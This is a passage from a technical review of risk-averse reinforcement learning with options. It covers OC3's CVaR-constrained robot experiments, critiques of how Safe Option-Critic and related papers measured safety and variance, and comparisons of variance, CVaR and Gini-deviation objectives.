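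Chow and Ghavamzadeh also prove that their trajectory-based algorithm converges to a local saddle point. Their proof requires the threshold to change fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The pseudocode for OC3 uses one step size for all three, so the proof doesn't directly apply to OC3.

### Experiments with three simulated robots

Hiraoka and colleagues tested OC3 on HalfCheetah, on the two-legged Walker2D and on HopperIceBlock, in which a one-legged robot must jump over or slide across a slippery block. Each robot had a continuous version, whose parameters were drawn from normal distributions cut off at both ends, and a discrete version, whose parameters took a common value with probability 0.9 and a rare value with probability 0.1.

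| Robot | Parameter | Continuous: mean (standard deviation), range | Discrete: common, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Torso mass | 7.0 (3.0), 1–13 | 1, 13 |
| HalfCheetah | Ground friction | 1.6 (0.8), 0.1–3.1 | 0.1, 3.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Joint damping | 6.0 (2.5), 1–11 | 1, 11 |
| Walker2D | Torso mass | 6.0 (1.5), 3–9 | 3, 9 |
| Walker2D | Ground friction | 1.9 (0.4), 0.9–2.9 | 0.9, 2.9 |
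| HopperIceBlock | Ground friction | 1.05 (0.475), 0.1–2.0 | 2.0, 0.1 |

They compared OC3 with three other ways of training options, all built on PPOC:

- SoftRobust minimises the average loss over the parameter distribution.
- WorstCase follows Mankowitz and colleagues and uses the worst parameter value in each TD error.
- EOOpt-0.1 trains only on the worst 10 per cent of episodes in each batch.

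Hiraoka and colleagues trained each method 36 times in each environment. They set the limit $\zeta$ to the best CVaR that any of the three baselines had achieved. The table gives the limit as a reward, so the agent's average reward in its worst 10 per cent of episodes had to be at least this high.

| Environment | Required reward in the worst 10% | OC3 runs that met the limit |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, continuous | 106.1 | 36 of 36 |
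| Walker2D, continuous | 1,169.9 | 35 of 36 |
| HopperIceBlock, continuous | 441.3 | 35 of 36 |
| HalfCheetah, discrete | −214.9 | 36 of 36 |
| Walker2D, discrete | 905.1 | 35 of 36 |
| HopperIceBlock, discrete | 331.7 | 36 of 36 |

In total, 213 of 216 runs met the limit. OC3 also had a better average CVaR than every baseline in all six environments, and a better average reward than WorstCase and EOOpt-0.1. The reward result is more informative because meeting the limit does not guarantee a higher average reward than those two cautious baselines. Any agent that meets the limit must match SoftRobust's CVaR, since the limit was at least that strict.

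In practice, a designer who set the limit this way would have to train three other kinds of agent first. Skipping that step would mean choosing a limit without knowing whether any policy can meet it.

EOOpt-0.1's weak results are surprising because it optimises the worst 10 per cent directly, so a fully trained version should have had the best CVaR of any method with the same information. Two likely reasons are that it discards nine-tenths of its episodes and that it doesn't track accumulated cost. Chow and Ghavamzadeh note that the best policy for a CVaR problem depends on accumulated cost as well as on the current state and time, and OC3's enlarged state includes this cost.

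The amount of data used for each update is unclear. Hiraoka and colleagues report updating the networks 977 times, once every 10,240 trajectories. That would be 10 million episodes per training run, so they probably mean time steps. If so, each batch contains only about ten full episodes of 1,000 steps, the usual length in HalfCheetah, and the worst 10 per cent is a single episode. OC3 would then have to average its threshold and multiplier updates over many batches to get reliable estimates.

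### What the robots learned

The behaviours differ most clearly in the discrete version of HopperIceBlock. SoftRobust learned to run with the torso bent far forward, which helped the robot jump over the block at the common friction of 2.0, but the robot slipped and fell at the rare value of 0.1. OC3 kept the torso upright and moved with small foot motions. It hopped onto the block and slid across on the ordinary floor, and stopped in front of the block on the slippery floor.

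OC3 avoided the fall by giving up the rest of the task, which fits the objective if a fall is penalised more than stopping. The CVaR is also easy to interpret in this environment. The slippery floor occurs in exactly 10 per cent of episodes, so if those episodes are the worst ones, the constraint limits the average loss on slippery floors.

Hiraoka and colleagues also looked at how the agents used their options. In HopperIceBlock, OC3 learned one option for walking on slippery ground and another for jumping onto the block. In HalfCheetah, it learned one for running and another, used mainly when the parameters had rare values, for steadying the body. These examples suggest that the options had different functions, but they don't suggest that options were necessary.

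A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer asked for a comparison with a CVaR method that doesn't use options, especially in HalfCheetah and Walker2D. The paper doesn't include one, although it would need only small changes, because an OC3 agent with a single option is an ordinary agent with the same constraint.

Hiraoka and colleagues also trained agents with the continuous distributions and tested them with uniform ones of varying width. OC3 outperformed SoftRobust when the range was wide, which suggests that the constraint also helps when the designer's distribution is wrong. In HopperIceBlock, however, widening the range mainly adds almost frictionless floors, which are close to the slippery conditions for which the constraint had prepared the agent. At twice the original width, 22 per cent of the friction values would be negative, and the test replaces those with 0.0001.

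Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledge that the parameter distribution may be wrong and that OC3 doesn't update it using data from the real environment. They suggest adding such updates in future work.

### When a parameter stays fixed

The proofs behind OC3 assume that the simulator draws its parameters independently for every state and time step, which is a form of the rectangularity assumption. This lets Hiraoka and colleagues replace all possible environments with one average environment, whose transition probabilities are averages over the parameters. But a robot's mass doesn't change from one step to the next, and in these experiments neither does the friction of the floor. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the environment could just as well draw a parameter at the start and keep it.

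Risk depends on whether an unknown parameter stays fixed or changes at every step. Suppose the parameter makes each step cost 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an episode has ten steps without discounting. The table compares the two cases.

| | Drawn once per episode | Redrawn at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Possible losses | 0 or 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Mean loss | 5 | 5 |
| Variance | 25 | 2.5 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 10 | 7.7 |

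When the simulator redraws the parameter, good and bad steps partly cancel each other out. Losses of 8 or more then occur in only 5.5 per cent of episodes, and losses of 7 make up the rest of the worst tenth. A CVaR limit of 8 would appear to hold in the average environment, but the real robot's CVaR would exceed it by 2 points.

The mean can also be wrong. Suppose half of all floors are so slippery that the robot falls on its first step, and the other half are safe. A robot that must cross ten cells succeeds on half of the floors. In the average environment, it has a 50 per cent chance of falling at each cell and succeeds only once in 1,024 attempts. An agent trained there would avoid the crossing far more than it should. The assumption can therefore make an agent either too bold or too cautious.

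The same problem affects the gradient. With parameters that stay fixed through an episode, the exact gradient for the intra-option policies is

$$\sum_p \Pr(p) \sum_{s,\omega} \mu_p(s,\omega) \sum_a \frac{\partial\pi_\omega(a \mid s)}{\partial\theta}\,Q_p(s,\omega,a)$$

where $s$ includes the number $x$, and $\mu_p$ and $Q_p$ are the discounted visits and expected losses under parameter $p$. The gradient in the paper averages the visits and the losses separately and then multiplies them. This loses the connection between them. If a robot reaches the block mostly on floors with good grip, for example, its behaviour at the block should depend mainly on what happens on those floors.

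Hiraoka and colleagues also allow a simpler way of collecting data, in which one parameter is drawn and kept for the whole trajectory. This avoids much of the problem. The losses then have the right distribution, so the agent can estimate the CVaR correctly even though the proof assumes something else. In the ten-step example, half of its episodes would correctly have a loss of 10. A policy gradient based on complete episodes would also be correct, because the parameters don't depend on the policy and each episode keeps its visits and losses together.

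The critic can still cause errors because the parameter isn't one of its inputs. Its estimate for a state averages over the floors the agent might be on, so it can be too high on a good floor and too low on a bad one. PPOC uses these estimates in place of part of the remaining loss. The running total $x$ sometimes reveals the parameter. In the ten-step example, a cost of 1 on the first step means that the other nine steps will also cost 1. On a real robot, high early costs might suggest a slippery floor without proving it.

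If the code follows the definitions in the paper, OC3's policy can use the running total to adapt to the floor, while the baselines act on the original state alone. Some of OC3's better performance may therefore come from this extra information rather than from its risk constraint. Giving SoftRobust the same running total would separate the two effects.

The WorstCase baseline chooses the worst parameter again at every step, so it can prepare for a robot that is heavy in one position and light in the next. Hiraoka and colleagues attribute the caution of such agents to planning for rare cases, but part of it may come from planning for robots that cannot exist. A fairer comparison would use the single parameter value with the highest expected loss over the whole episode, which is how their paper defines the worst case. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* cites earlier work by Mannor,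 Mebel and Xu on robust MDPs with coupled uncertainty, where parameters vary together.

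## How the safety of these agents was measured

Hiraoka and colleagues judged OC3 partly by its average return in the worst tenth of episodes. Jain and colleagues judged Safe Option-Critic mainly by the width of the band around a learning curve. Both groups treat their results as evidence of safety, but a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The table compares the experiments, using "Return-variance option-critic" for Jain and Precup's 2019 method.

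| Algorithm and task | What was made unsafe or uncertain | Measure | Training runs | Test rollouts per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARiCoS, soccer striker | Missing a target return | Goals, captures, time-outs, average reward | 3 | 100 |
| Robust options, CartPole and Acrobot | Pole length, arm mass | Average reward at each setting | Not stated | 100 per setting |
| Safe Option-Critic, four rooms | Ice with random rewards | Spread of returns, visits to each cell | 50 | 80 test trials in total |
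| Safe Option-Critic, puddle world | Puddle with random rewards | Spread of returns, visits to the puddle | 50 | Not stated |
| Safe Option-Critic, Atari | Nothing added | Mean and spread of scores | 5, or possibly 1 | 100 |
| Return-variance option-critic, four rooms | Ice with random rewards | Spread of returns, return variance by starting cell | 50, of which 25 or a separate 25 for the variance | 100 per starting cell |
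| Return-variance option-critic, MuJoCo | Nothing added | Spread of returns | 10 | None reported |
| OC3, three robots | Mass, friction, joint damping | Average reward, average of the worst 10% | 36 | Not stated |

### Spread across training runs and across rollouts

Suppose a researcher trains many agents, runs one episode with each, and finds that the returns have a mean of 40 and a variance of 400. Two different groups of policies could produce these figures. In one group, every policy has a mean return of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. In the other, each policy gets the same return in every episode, which is 20 for half of the policies and 60 for the other half.

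The difference matters to users of these agents. In the first group, the return of each new episode is uncertain, however well the user knows the policy. In the second, a single test episode identifies a bad policy, and the user can discard it. A penalty on return variance applies only to the first kind of spread, because every policy in the second group has a return variance of 0 and would incur no penalty.

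By the law of total variance, the variance of 400 equals the average return variance of the individual policies plus the variance of their mean returns. These terms are $400$ and $0$ for the first group, and $0$ and $400$ for the second.

When each policy's return is averaged over $m$ episodes, the variance between the plotted averages is the first term divided by $m$, plus the second term. At $m = 100$, the first group's band shrinks to a standard deviation of 2, while the second group's stays at 20. A band across policies that are each averaged over many episodes therefore leaves out nearly all the variance that the objective penalises.

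Random starting positions add a third kind of spread in the returns. In four rooms, an agent that reaches the goal in 2 steps gets a return of 49.5, and one that needs 20 steps gets 41.3, even if both trips are predictable. Jain and Precup's objective penalises the variance from each starting pair and then averages, so this difference adds nothing to the penalty. A test that pools returns from all starting cells would count it as risk.

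*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) proposed separate measures for variability across training runs, across time within a run, and across rollouts of a fixed policy. The option papers mostly report variability across training runs, although their objectives concern variability across rollouts.

### Which published plots measure which

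The learning curves for Safe Option-Critic in four rooms and puddle world show the standard deviation across 50 training runs as a band. If each point comes from one episode per run, the band mixes all three kinds of spread. The policies are also still changing during training, so a run that learns late widens the band. The penalised agents could have a narrower band just because they all learned at about the same speed.

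Jain and colleagues also plot the sum of absolute TD errors, again with a band across runs. This is close to the quantity their method penalises, so a reduction confirms that the penalty works as an optimisation target. But TD errors also include the critic's mistakes, and the two critics in the comparison learned at different speeds.

The counts of visits to each cell are more direct evidence, because they record where the agents went. However, the four-rooms counts come from tests after learning, while the paper's stated aim is to reduce visits to risky states "during the learning process". An agent could step on the ice hundreds of times while learning to avoid it and still look safe in the final test.

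The standard deviation of the Atari scores is calculated from games played after training. If one trained agent played all 100 games, it measures how much a single policy's score varies from game to game. If the published figure pools games from five agents, it also includes differences between the agents.

The clearest measurement of return variance is Jain and Precup's map of four rooms, which excludes differences between policies and between starting cells. Their MuJoCo plots show variation across training runs as a band, and variation over the last 50 training iterations as bars at the end of each curve. If each point averages a batch of episodes, as is usual with PPO, these bars mainly show how much performance changes over time.

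OC3's measure fits its objective. Hiraoka and colleagues report the average of the worst 10 per cent of losses, averaged over 36 training runs. Their plots show 95 per cent confidence intervals, which with 36 runs extend about a third of a standard deviation to each side of the average. The variance papers plot standard deviations, so a reader who compared the two would think OC3's results varied only about a third as much as they do.

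Mankowitz and colleagues plot the average reward of their robust options at each pole length and arm mass. The lowest point on each curve roughly matches their worst-case objective, but an average gives little information about how much the reward varies between episodes. In CartPole, where the maximum is 200, an average of 190 could mean that every episode ends at 190 steps, or that 5 per cent fail immediately and the rest reach 200.

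For the soccer experiment, Mankowitz and colleagues do not report the share of episodes that reached the target, although 100 test episodes would have been enough to estimate it with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The only endings they report are goals and time-outs, which account for just 48.7 of every 100 episodes for the agent trained on expected return. Many of the rest may have ended in captures by the goalkeeper.

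### Choosing the penalty weight on the reported result

For the four-rooms experiment, Jain and colleagues chose the penalty weight that gave a low standard deviation and a high mean return. They then reported the same two quantities as the evidence that the method works. This makes a method look better than it is, because the chosen weight's results are partly due to lucky runs.

Suppose the penalty has no effect, and a researcher tries four weights with 50 training runs each. If the returns are normally distributed, the smallest of the four standard deviations will on average be about 10 per cent below the true value. The researcher could then wrongly report that the penalty reduced the spread by 10 per cent. Choosing the weight with one set of runs and reporting results from new ones removes this bias.

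The Atari comparison has the same problem, and the agents also differed in their exploration rate, which is the probability of choosing an option at random. Jain and colleagues tuned this rate for the agent without a penalty, which is fair to the baseline. But the agents with $\psi = 0.05$ used a rate of 0.2 or 0.3 depending on the game, while all the other agents used 0.2. The best Q\*Bert result came from an agent with $\psi = 0.05$, so the exploration rate may have contributed to it.

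### Hazards made of zero-mean noise

In the grid and puddle experiments, the dangerous area is harmful only because its rewards vary around zero. Avoiding the area, lowering the return variance and being safe are therefore the same thing in these environments, so the experiments cannot test whether variance is a good measure of safety.

A small change to the four rooms environment would separate harmless noise from the risk of injury. One hallway would have harmless noise with a standard deviation of 8, as in the 2019 experiment. In the other, a step would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury worth −100. With $\psi = 0.1$ and no discounting, the two steps would contribute to the penalised objective as follows.

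| Hallway | Mean reward | Variance | Reduction in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless noise | 0 | 64 | 6.4 |
| Rare injury | −0.1 | 10 | 1.1 |

The variance-penalised agent would take the hallway with the injuries, which would lower the variance of its return. An ordinary agent without the penalty would prefer the harmless noise. If the injury did not affect the reward, neither agent would have a reason to avoid it.

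Counting visits to the ice does not solve this problem, because every step on the ice adds the same amount of variance, so fewer visits and lower variance are two measurements of one effect. Independent evidence would require a harm that can occur without changing the variance much, and a high-variance area where nothing bad happens.

### Game scores without a count of harm

The Atari experiments have no designated hazard. A low score in Ms. Pacman may mean that a ghost caught the player early, or that the player survived a long time but ate few pellets. A high score can come from taking risks, since chasing frightened ghosts earns bonus points.

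In Ms. Pacman and Amidar, losing a life is an obvious harmful event. Jain and colleagues could have measured lives lost per 1,000 steps over all 100 games to test whether the penalised agents stay alive longer. They would need a rate because each game ends after a fixed number of lost lives, so the count per game would be nearly the same for every agent.

### How uncertain variance and tail estimates are

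A sample variance is much less precise than most readers would expect. For $n$ independent samples from a normal distribution, its standard error relative to the true variance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}$$

The table gives this error for several sample sizes, most of them from the experiments above. For two groups of that size with the same true spread, the last column shows how many times larger one group's sample standard deviation must be than the other's for the gap to arise by chance in fewer than 5 per cent of comparisons.

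| Samples per group | Error of the variance | Ratio of standard deviations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 6.2 |
| 10 | 47% | 2.0 |
| 36 | 24% | 1.4 |
| 50 | 20% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 14% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 1.06 |

The MuJoCo experiments of Jain and Precup used 10 training runs per method. With so few runs, one method's band has to be about twice as wide as the other's before the difference is convincing. The estimates in the four-rooms map are more reliable because each cell combines 25 policies with 100 rollouts each. If the policies are equally variable, the error in the average variance is about 3 per cent.

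In the Atari game Q\*Bert, the standard deviation is 1.8 times as large without the penalty as with the best penalty weight. In Ms. Pacman the ratio is 1.26. If each standard deviation comes from 100 games of one agent, the Q\*Bert difference is well beyond chance for the two agents compared. The Ms. Pacman ratio would just pass the test for a single comparison, but it falls short of the roughly 1.29 that should be required after trying four weights. Neither result shows that new training runs would give the same difference.

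Similar caution applies to the soccer agents. The losing striker averaged 74.3 goals in 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of 6.5 across three agents. Even if the three agents were identical, the expected standard deviation from luck in the test episodes would be about 4.4. Three values are far too few to tell whether the agents differed in skill.

All these calculations assume normal distributions, and rare accidents make the errors much larger. Suppose a policy has an accident in 1 per cent of rollouts and otherwise always gets the same return. With 100 rollouts, the error of the variance estimate is about 99 per cent. In 37 per cent of such tests no accident happens, so the estimated variance is 0. Reducing the error to 14 per cent would take nearly 5,000 rollouts.

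Averages over the worst cases depend on even fewer observations. With 100 rollouts, the worst 10 per cent is 10 episodes. If returns are normally distributed, the standard error of their average is about 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the mean of all 100. With 10 rollouts, the worst 10 per cent is a single episode. On average, its return is about 0.22 standard deviations higher than the true average of the worst 10 per cent, because a small sample usually misses the most extreme outcomes.

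Hiraoka and colleagues do not report how many rollouts they used for each tail average, so the precision of their pass rate is unknown. A policy whose true CVaR is exactly at the limit would pass about half the time.

Random draws may also miss some of the hardest conditions. In the discrete HalfCheetah environment, each of three parameters has a rare value with probability 0.1. If the simulator draws them independently, all three take their rare values in only 1 episode in 1,000, and a test of 100 episodes has a 90 per cent chance of including none of these. Hiraoka and colleagues also plot performance against the value of each parameter. This reveals weaknesses that random sampling could miss, but not those that appear only with a particular combination of values.

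### A sounder test

Testing should begin after learning has stopped. The researcher freezes the intra-option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options, and turns off any exploration the agent would not use in deployment. If the agent still draws its actions or options at random, the test should keep that randomness, because it contributes to the return variance that a user would face.

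The next step is to run many rollouts of each policy from the same starting conditions. With $K$ policies and $m$ rollouts each, let $\bar G_k$ be the mean return of policy $k$ and $S_k^2$ its sample variance. The two kinds of spread are then

$$\text{within policies} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k S_k^2, \qquad \text{between policies} = \mathrm{Var}(\bar G_k) - \frac{1}{mK}\sum_k S_k^2$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\bar G_k)$ is the sample variance of the policy means. For instance, 30 policies with 200 rollouts each might have an average variance of 400, while the variance of their means is 27. Of that 27, 2 comes from the limited number of rollouts, which leaves 25 for real differences between policies. A typical policy's return then has a standard deviation of 20, and the policies' true means have a standard deviation of 5.

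If OC3 trained for about 10 million time steps per run, 1,000 test episodes of 1,000 steps each would add only a tenth to the computation. The later actor-critic without options used 800 rollouts per policy in four rooms. More rollouts cannot replace more training runs, however, because a claim about an algorithm has to hold for policies it has not yet produced.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends confidence intervals obtained by resampling the runs, and plots of the whole distribution of scores. Both suit risk-averse agents. It also recommends summarising performance with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs. This gives a stable estimate of typical performance but is unsuitable for a safety test, which must include the worst runs.

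To show a trade-off, the researcher should train agents with several penalty weights, including zero, and plot mean return against return variance. Each weight should get the same step sizes or the same tuning effort. The plot should also include an agent that stands still, because it has no variance and no useful return. Average returns in the worst 10 per cent and 1 per cent of rollouts would show whether the penalty removed bad outcomes or only good ones.

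Harm needs to be recorded separately from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) did this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent earns rewards for the task and incurs separate costs for events such as entering a hazard. They recommend reporting the average return, the average cost per episode and the rate of costs over all of training, which would reveal an agent that becomes safe only after many accidents. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach to more robots and tasks.

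The average cost can be low even if a few episodes are disastrous. For risk-averse options, it would be better to follow Tangri and Calliess, who in 2026 evaluated Canary by counting the episodes that exceeded a cost limit and the training runs that met the target. Such counts need many rollouts to establish that harmful events are rare. If none occurs in $n$ rollouts, the 95 per cent upper limit on their probability is roughly $3/n$. A hundred rollouts without an accident therefore can't rule out an accident rate of 3 per cent, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

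The test should also change the environment. Mankowitz and colleagues tested only pole lengths within the range used for robust training, and their arm masses went up to 5.5 kilograms, slightly above the training maximum of 5. Hiraoka and colleagues went further by widening their parameter ranges. Physical properties such as mass should stay fixed during each rollout, and the results should show the mean and variance of the return at each value, so that the effect of an unknown parameter can be separated from ordinary randomness.

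None of the tests of variance-penalised options changed the environment after training. A simple first test would be to move the ice to the other hallway. An agent that stores a separate value for every cell has learned which cells were noisy but not how to recognise ice, so it would probably walk across the new patch.

Finally, testing whether the penalty lowers risk more when the agent has options requires four agents: one with options and one flat agent, which chooses single actions, each with and without the penalty. None of the variance or CVaR experiments in the table includes the penalised flat agent. Safe Option-Critic's Atari comparison includes flat agents, but none with a penalty.

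A fifth agent would help to explain any advantage. It would have the same options and penalty, but each option would stop after one step, as in the experiments of Liu and Jing. If this agent were as safe as the one with longer options, the advantage would come from having several policies to choose between rather than from options that last several steps.

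## What the objectives share and where they disagree

A good test measures the distribution of an agent's returns, but it can't show which distribution is safest. Each algorithm defines that through its own objective, and the objectives lead to different choices even in the earlier example of a short noisy route and a long quiet one. The table assumes normally distributed noise.

| Objective | Short route | Long route | Better route |
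|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 45.7 | 44.8 | Short |
| Mean minus 0.1 × return variance | 24.9 | 44.8 | Long |
| Average of the worst 10 per cent | 20.4 | 44.8 | Long |
| Chance of a return of at least 40 | 65% | 100% | Long |
| Chance of a return of at least 50 | 38% | 0% | Short |
| Worst-case mean, if the noisy reward's mean is uncertain by 5 | 40.9 | 44.8 | Long |
| Worst-case mean, if it is uncertain by 0.5 | 45.2 | 44.8 | Short |

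Safe Option-Critic's formal objective favours the short route, just as the plain mean does, because its penalty misses any noise after the first step.

The variance penalty and the average of the worst 10 per cent of returns both rank the long route above the short one, but they respond differently to the amount of noise. On the short route, the variance penalty subtracts 20.8 points from the mean, and the average of the worst 10 per cent is 25.3 points below the mean. Halving the standard deviation of the noise would reduce these figures to 5.2 and 12.6, because the penalty is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, while the other figure is proportional to the standard deviation itself.

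OC3 sets a minimum for the worst-case average instead of maximising it. If the minimum is 20, the agent takes the short route because its mean return is higher. If the minimum is 25, the agent cannot take the short route every time.

For an agent with a target, the choice depends on whether the target is above or below 44.77. The long route always reaches a target of 44 but never reaches 45, while the short route reaches 45 in 52 per cent of episodes. When the target is 45, the objective treats a return of 44.77 like a return of 0, even though it misses by only 0.23.

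An agent that plans for the worst model compares mean returns and ignores the size of the noise. It therefore takes the long route only if the noisy reward's true mean could be more than about 0.95 below its estimate.

The objectives diverge further if the long route's goal is worth either 40 or 60, with equal probability. An agent that plans for the worst model values the long route at 35.8, so it takes the short one. An agent penalised for variance in its return still takes the long route, because that route's return never varies within either environment. So does an agent that maximises the average of its worst 10 per cent of returns, which is 35.8 on the long route and 20.4 on the short one. Mankowitz and colleagues and Hiraoka and colleagues both set out to protect agents against uncertain models, but their criteria lead to opposite routes here.

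If one policy returns at least as much as another whatever happens, the mean, the CVaR, the chance of reaching a target and the worst-case mean all rank it at least as high, but a variance penalty can rank it lower.

### Objections to variance

Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed return of 0 and a gamble that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The gamble can't turn out worse than the guaranteed 0, but it has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores $5 - 25\psi$ when variance is penalised with weight $\psi$. If $\psi$ exceeds 0.2, the agent turns down the gamble. Jain and Precup used a weight of 0.5 in one of their experiments.

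Counting only returns below the mean doesn't solve this. The chance of winning 10 raises the mean to 5, so a return of 0 counts as a shortfall. The semi-variance, which averages the squared shortfalls, is 12.5, and the agent still refuses the gamble if the weight exceeds 0.4.

The objection has much less force when returns are roughly normal, because the mean and variance then determine the whole distribution. Suppose a policy has the best average over its worst 10 per cent of episodes and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With normal returns, the same policy also maximises the mean minus $\psi$ times the variance, for a weight of

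$$\psi = \frac{1.755}{2\sigma}$$

For a standard deviation of 10, the weight is about 0.088. A designer who cares about bad outcomes therefore loses nothing by penalising variance if the weight is right. Returns are often close to normally distributed when they add up many small, independent rewards, but not when one crash or goal determines the episode's outcome.

High returns are sometimes as unwelcome as low ones. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives the example of depositing material on a surface to manufacture parts that should all be alike, where a part with too much material is a failure, as is one with too little.

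The weight's dependence on the reward scale is easier to handle. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten and divides $\psi$ by ten, the best policy stays the same. But each new task still needs its own weight.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis raise the more fundamental objection that Bellman's principle of optimality does not hold for mean-variance problems. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal from wherever the agent has arrived. In the earlier example with outcomes of 40 and 60, the best plan at $\psi = 0.2$ includes taking a guaranteed 40 in the second cell. Once there, however, the agent is choosing between two certain returns and would score higher by taking the 60.

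Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a smaller example in which the achievable return depends on the agent's memory. The agent can stop immediately with 0, or receive 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose another reward of 0 or 1. If the variance of the total must be zero, an agent that remembers its first reward can always finish with 1, while an agent that sees only the current state has to stop immediately with 0.

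The problem is also NP-hard. The proof uses a task in which half of the episodes end immediately with a total of 0. In the other half, the agent passes through a series of states, and in each one it must add or subtract a given whole number. The variance is zero only if the numbers cancel out. The numbers 3, 5 and 8 can, since $3 + 5 - 8 = 0$, but there is probably no algorithm that can quickly decide this for every long list.

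The problem is easier when rewards are small whole numbers, because the state can include the running total of rewards without becoming too large. Linear programming can then approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance. The problem stays hard, even with such rewards, for agents that see only the state and the time. Option-critic agents also don't record their past rewards, so they may be unable to learn the best policy for a variance penalty however long they train.

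Finding efficient exact methods is still an open area of research. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) was motivated by the lack of an efficient approach. Xu and Mannor proved that maximising the chance of reaching a target return is also NP-hard, so computational hardness is not a reason to prefer that objective.

Variance is also practical to estimate, since an agent needs just one more critic. The alternative is to learn the whole distribution of returns and calculate any measure of risk from it. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) argues that penalising variance typically takes less data when the designer wants a single risk-averse policy, while the full distribution allows a richer analysis afterwards. This claim comes from the paper's review of earlier methods, not from a direct comparison.

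### Gini deviation

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, proposed replacing variance with the Gini deviation. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the returns of two independent episodes under the same policy, the two measures are

$$\mathrm{GD}(X) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|X_1 - X_2|, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(X) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,(X_1 - X_2)^2$$

The Gini deviation differs from the variance only in that it doesn't square the gap between the two returns, so multiplying every reward by ten makes the Gini deviation ten times as large and the variance a hundred times as large. The Gini deviation is 8.1 on the short route. The long route scores higher once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.11, whatever the scale of the rewards.

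The Gini deviation also has a form based on ranks. Let $q_\alpha$ be the return that a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes fall below. The penalised objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X] - \lambda\,\mathrm{GD}(X) = \int_0^1 q_\alpha\,\bigl(1 + \lambda(1 - 2\alpha)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The worst returns have a weight of $1+\lambda$ and the best a weight of $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is at most 1, no weight is negative, so improving a return never lowers the score. The gamble between 0 and 10 has a Gini deviation of 2.5 and scores at least 2.5, so the agent accepts it.

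This property also matters during learning. Suppose an agent reaches a goal worth 45 in a fraction $q$ of episodes and otherwise gets 0. With a variance penalty at $\psi = 0.1$, its score is

$$45q - 202.5\,q(1-q)$$

With a variance penalty, the score falls as the probability of success $q$ rises from 0 to about 0.39. An agent that succeeds in fewer than about 39 per cent of episodes can therefore improve its score by failing more often, and may learn never to reach the goal. With a Gini penalty whose weight is at most 1, succeeding more often always raises the score.

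Luo and colleagues tested penalties on return variance and on per-step variance in a maze with two routes to the goal. Each ordinary move gave a reward of −1. The shorter route crossed a cell that gave −15, −1 or 13, also with a mean of −1. When the goal was worth 20, an agent with an ordinary variance gradient learned to take the longer, lower-variance route. Raising the goal reward to 40 didn't change the return variance of either complete route, but three methods that penalise return variance then performed worse. Mean-variance policy iteration, which penalises per-step variance, found the lower-variance route when the goal was worth 20 but not when it was worth 40.

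In a simulated lunar lander with noise added to the reward for landing on the right, agents with the Gini penalty landed on the left more often than ordinary agents and earned similar returns. The variance methods did not learn to land. The Gini penalty had less of an advantage in MuJoCo, where mean-variance policy iteration also learned to avoid noisy regions in all three tasks, although it failed when moving forward made the reward less noisy.

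Each curve in these tests averages 10 training runs. The Gini method needs a batch of complete episodes (10 to 50 in these experiments) for each policy update, so it can't learn at every step as option-critic does.

Both this paper and its sequel also state the inequality $\mathrm{Var}(X) \ge \sqrt3\,\mathrm{GD}(X)$, which is false in general. It holds if the variance is replaced by the standard deviation. For a return spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 0.083 and the right-hand side is 0.289. The algorithm doesn't depend on the inequality, but a designer who used the inequality to convert a limit on one measure into a limit on the other could get the wrong limit.

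The sequel, *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025), corrects a bias in the 2023 gradient estimate by comparing each return with all the others in its batch. It also compares nine measures of spread. In the maze, with four kinds of noise, only variance and semi-variance failed to produce risk-averse policies reliably. In the lunar lander, four measures led agents to land on the quiet side more than 80 per cent of the time: Gini deviation, CVaR deviation, mean absolute deviation and the square root of the semi-variance. With standard deviation, agents landed there less than 60 per cent of the time.

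CVaR deviation, the gap between the mean and the average of the worst cases, did at least as well as Gini deviation and learned slightly faster in the maze. Penalising it with weight $\lambda$ gives

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}(X)$$

Designers can avoid the problems with variance by using a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR, so they don't need a new measure of risk.

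Luo and colleagues attribute the failures of the variance penalty to its squared term, which makes gradient estimates very noisy. They seem to have measured that noise before multiplying the gradients by the penalty weight. If so, the result depends on the units of reward, because the gradient of the variance is in squared reward units, and shrinking all the rewards enough would make it the least noisy of the gradients compared. The failed training runs are better evidence against variance, since each measure had its own penalty weight.

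An objective that is less sensitive to extreme returns is useful while an agent is learning, but it can hide rare disasters. The table shows three losses with the same mean.

| Loss and probability | Mean loss | Variance | Gini deviation | Average loss in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, in 1 of 10 episodes | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 100, in 1 of 100 | 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 10 |
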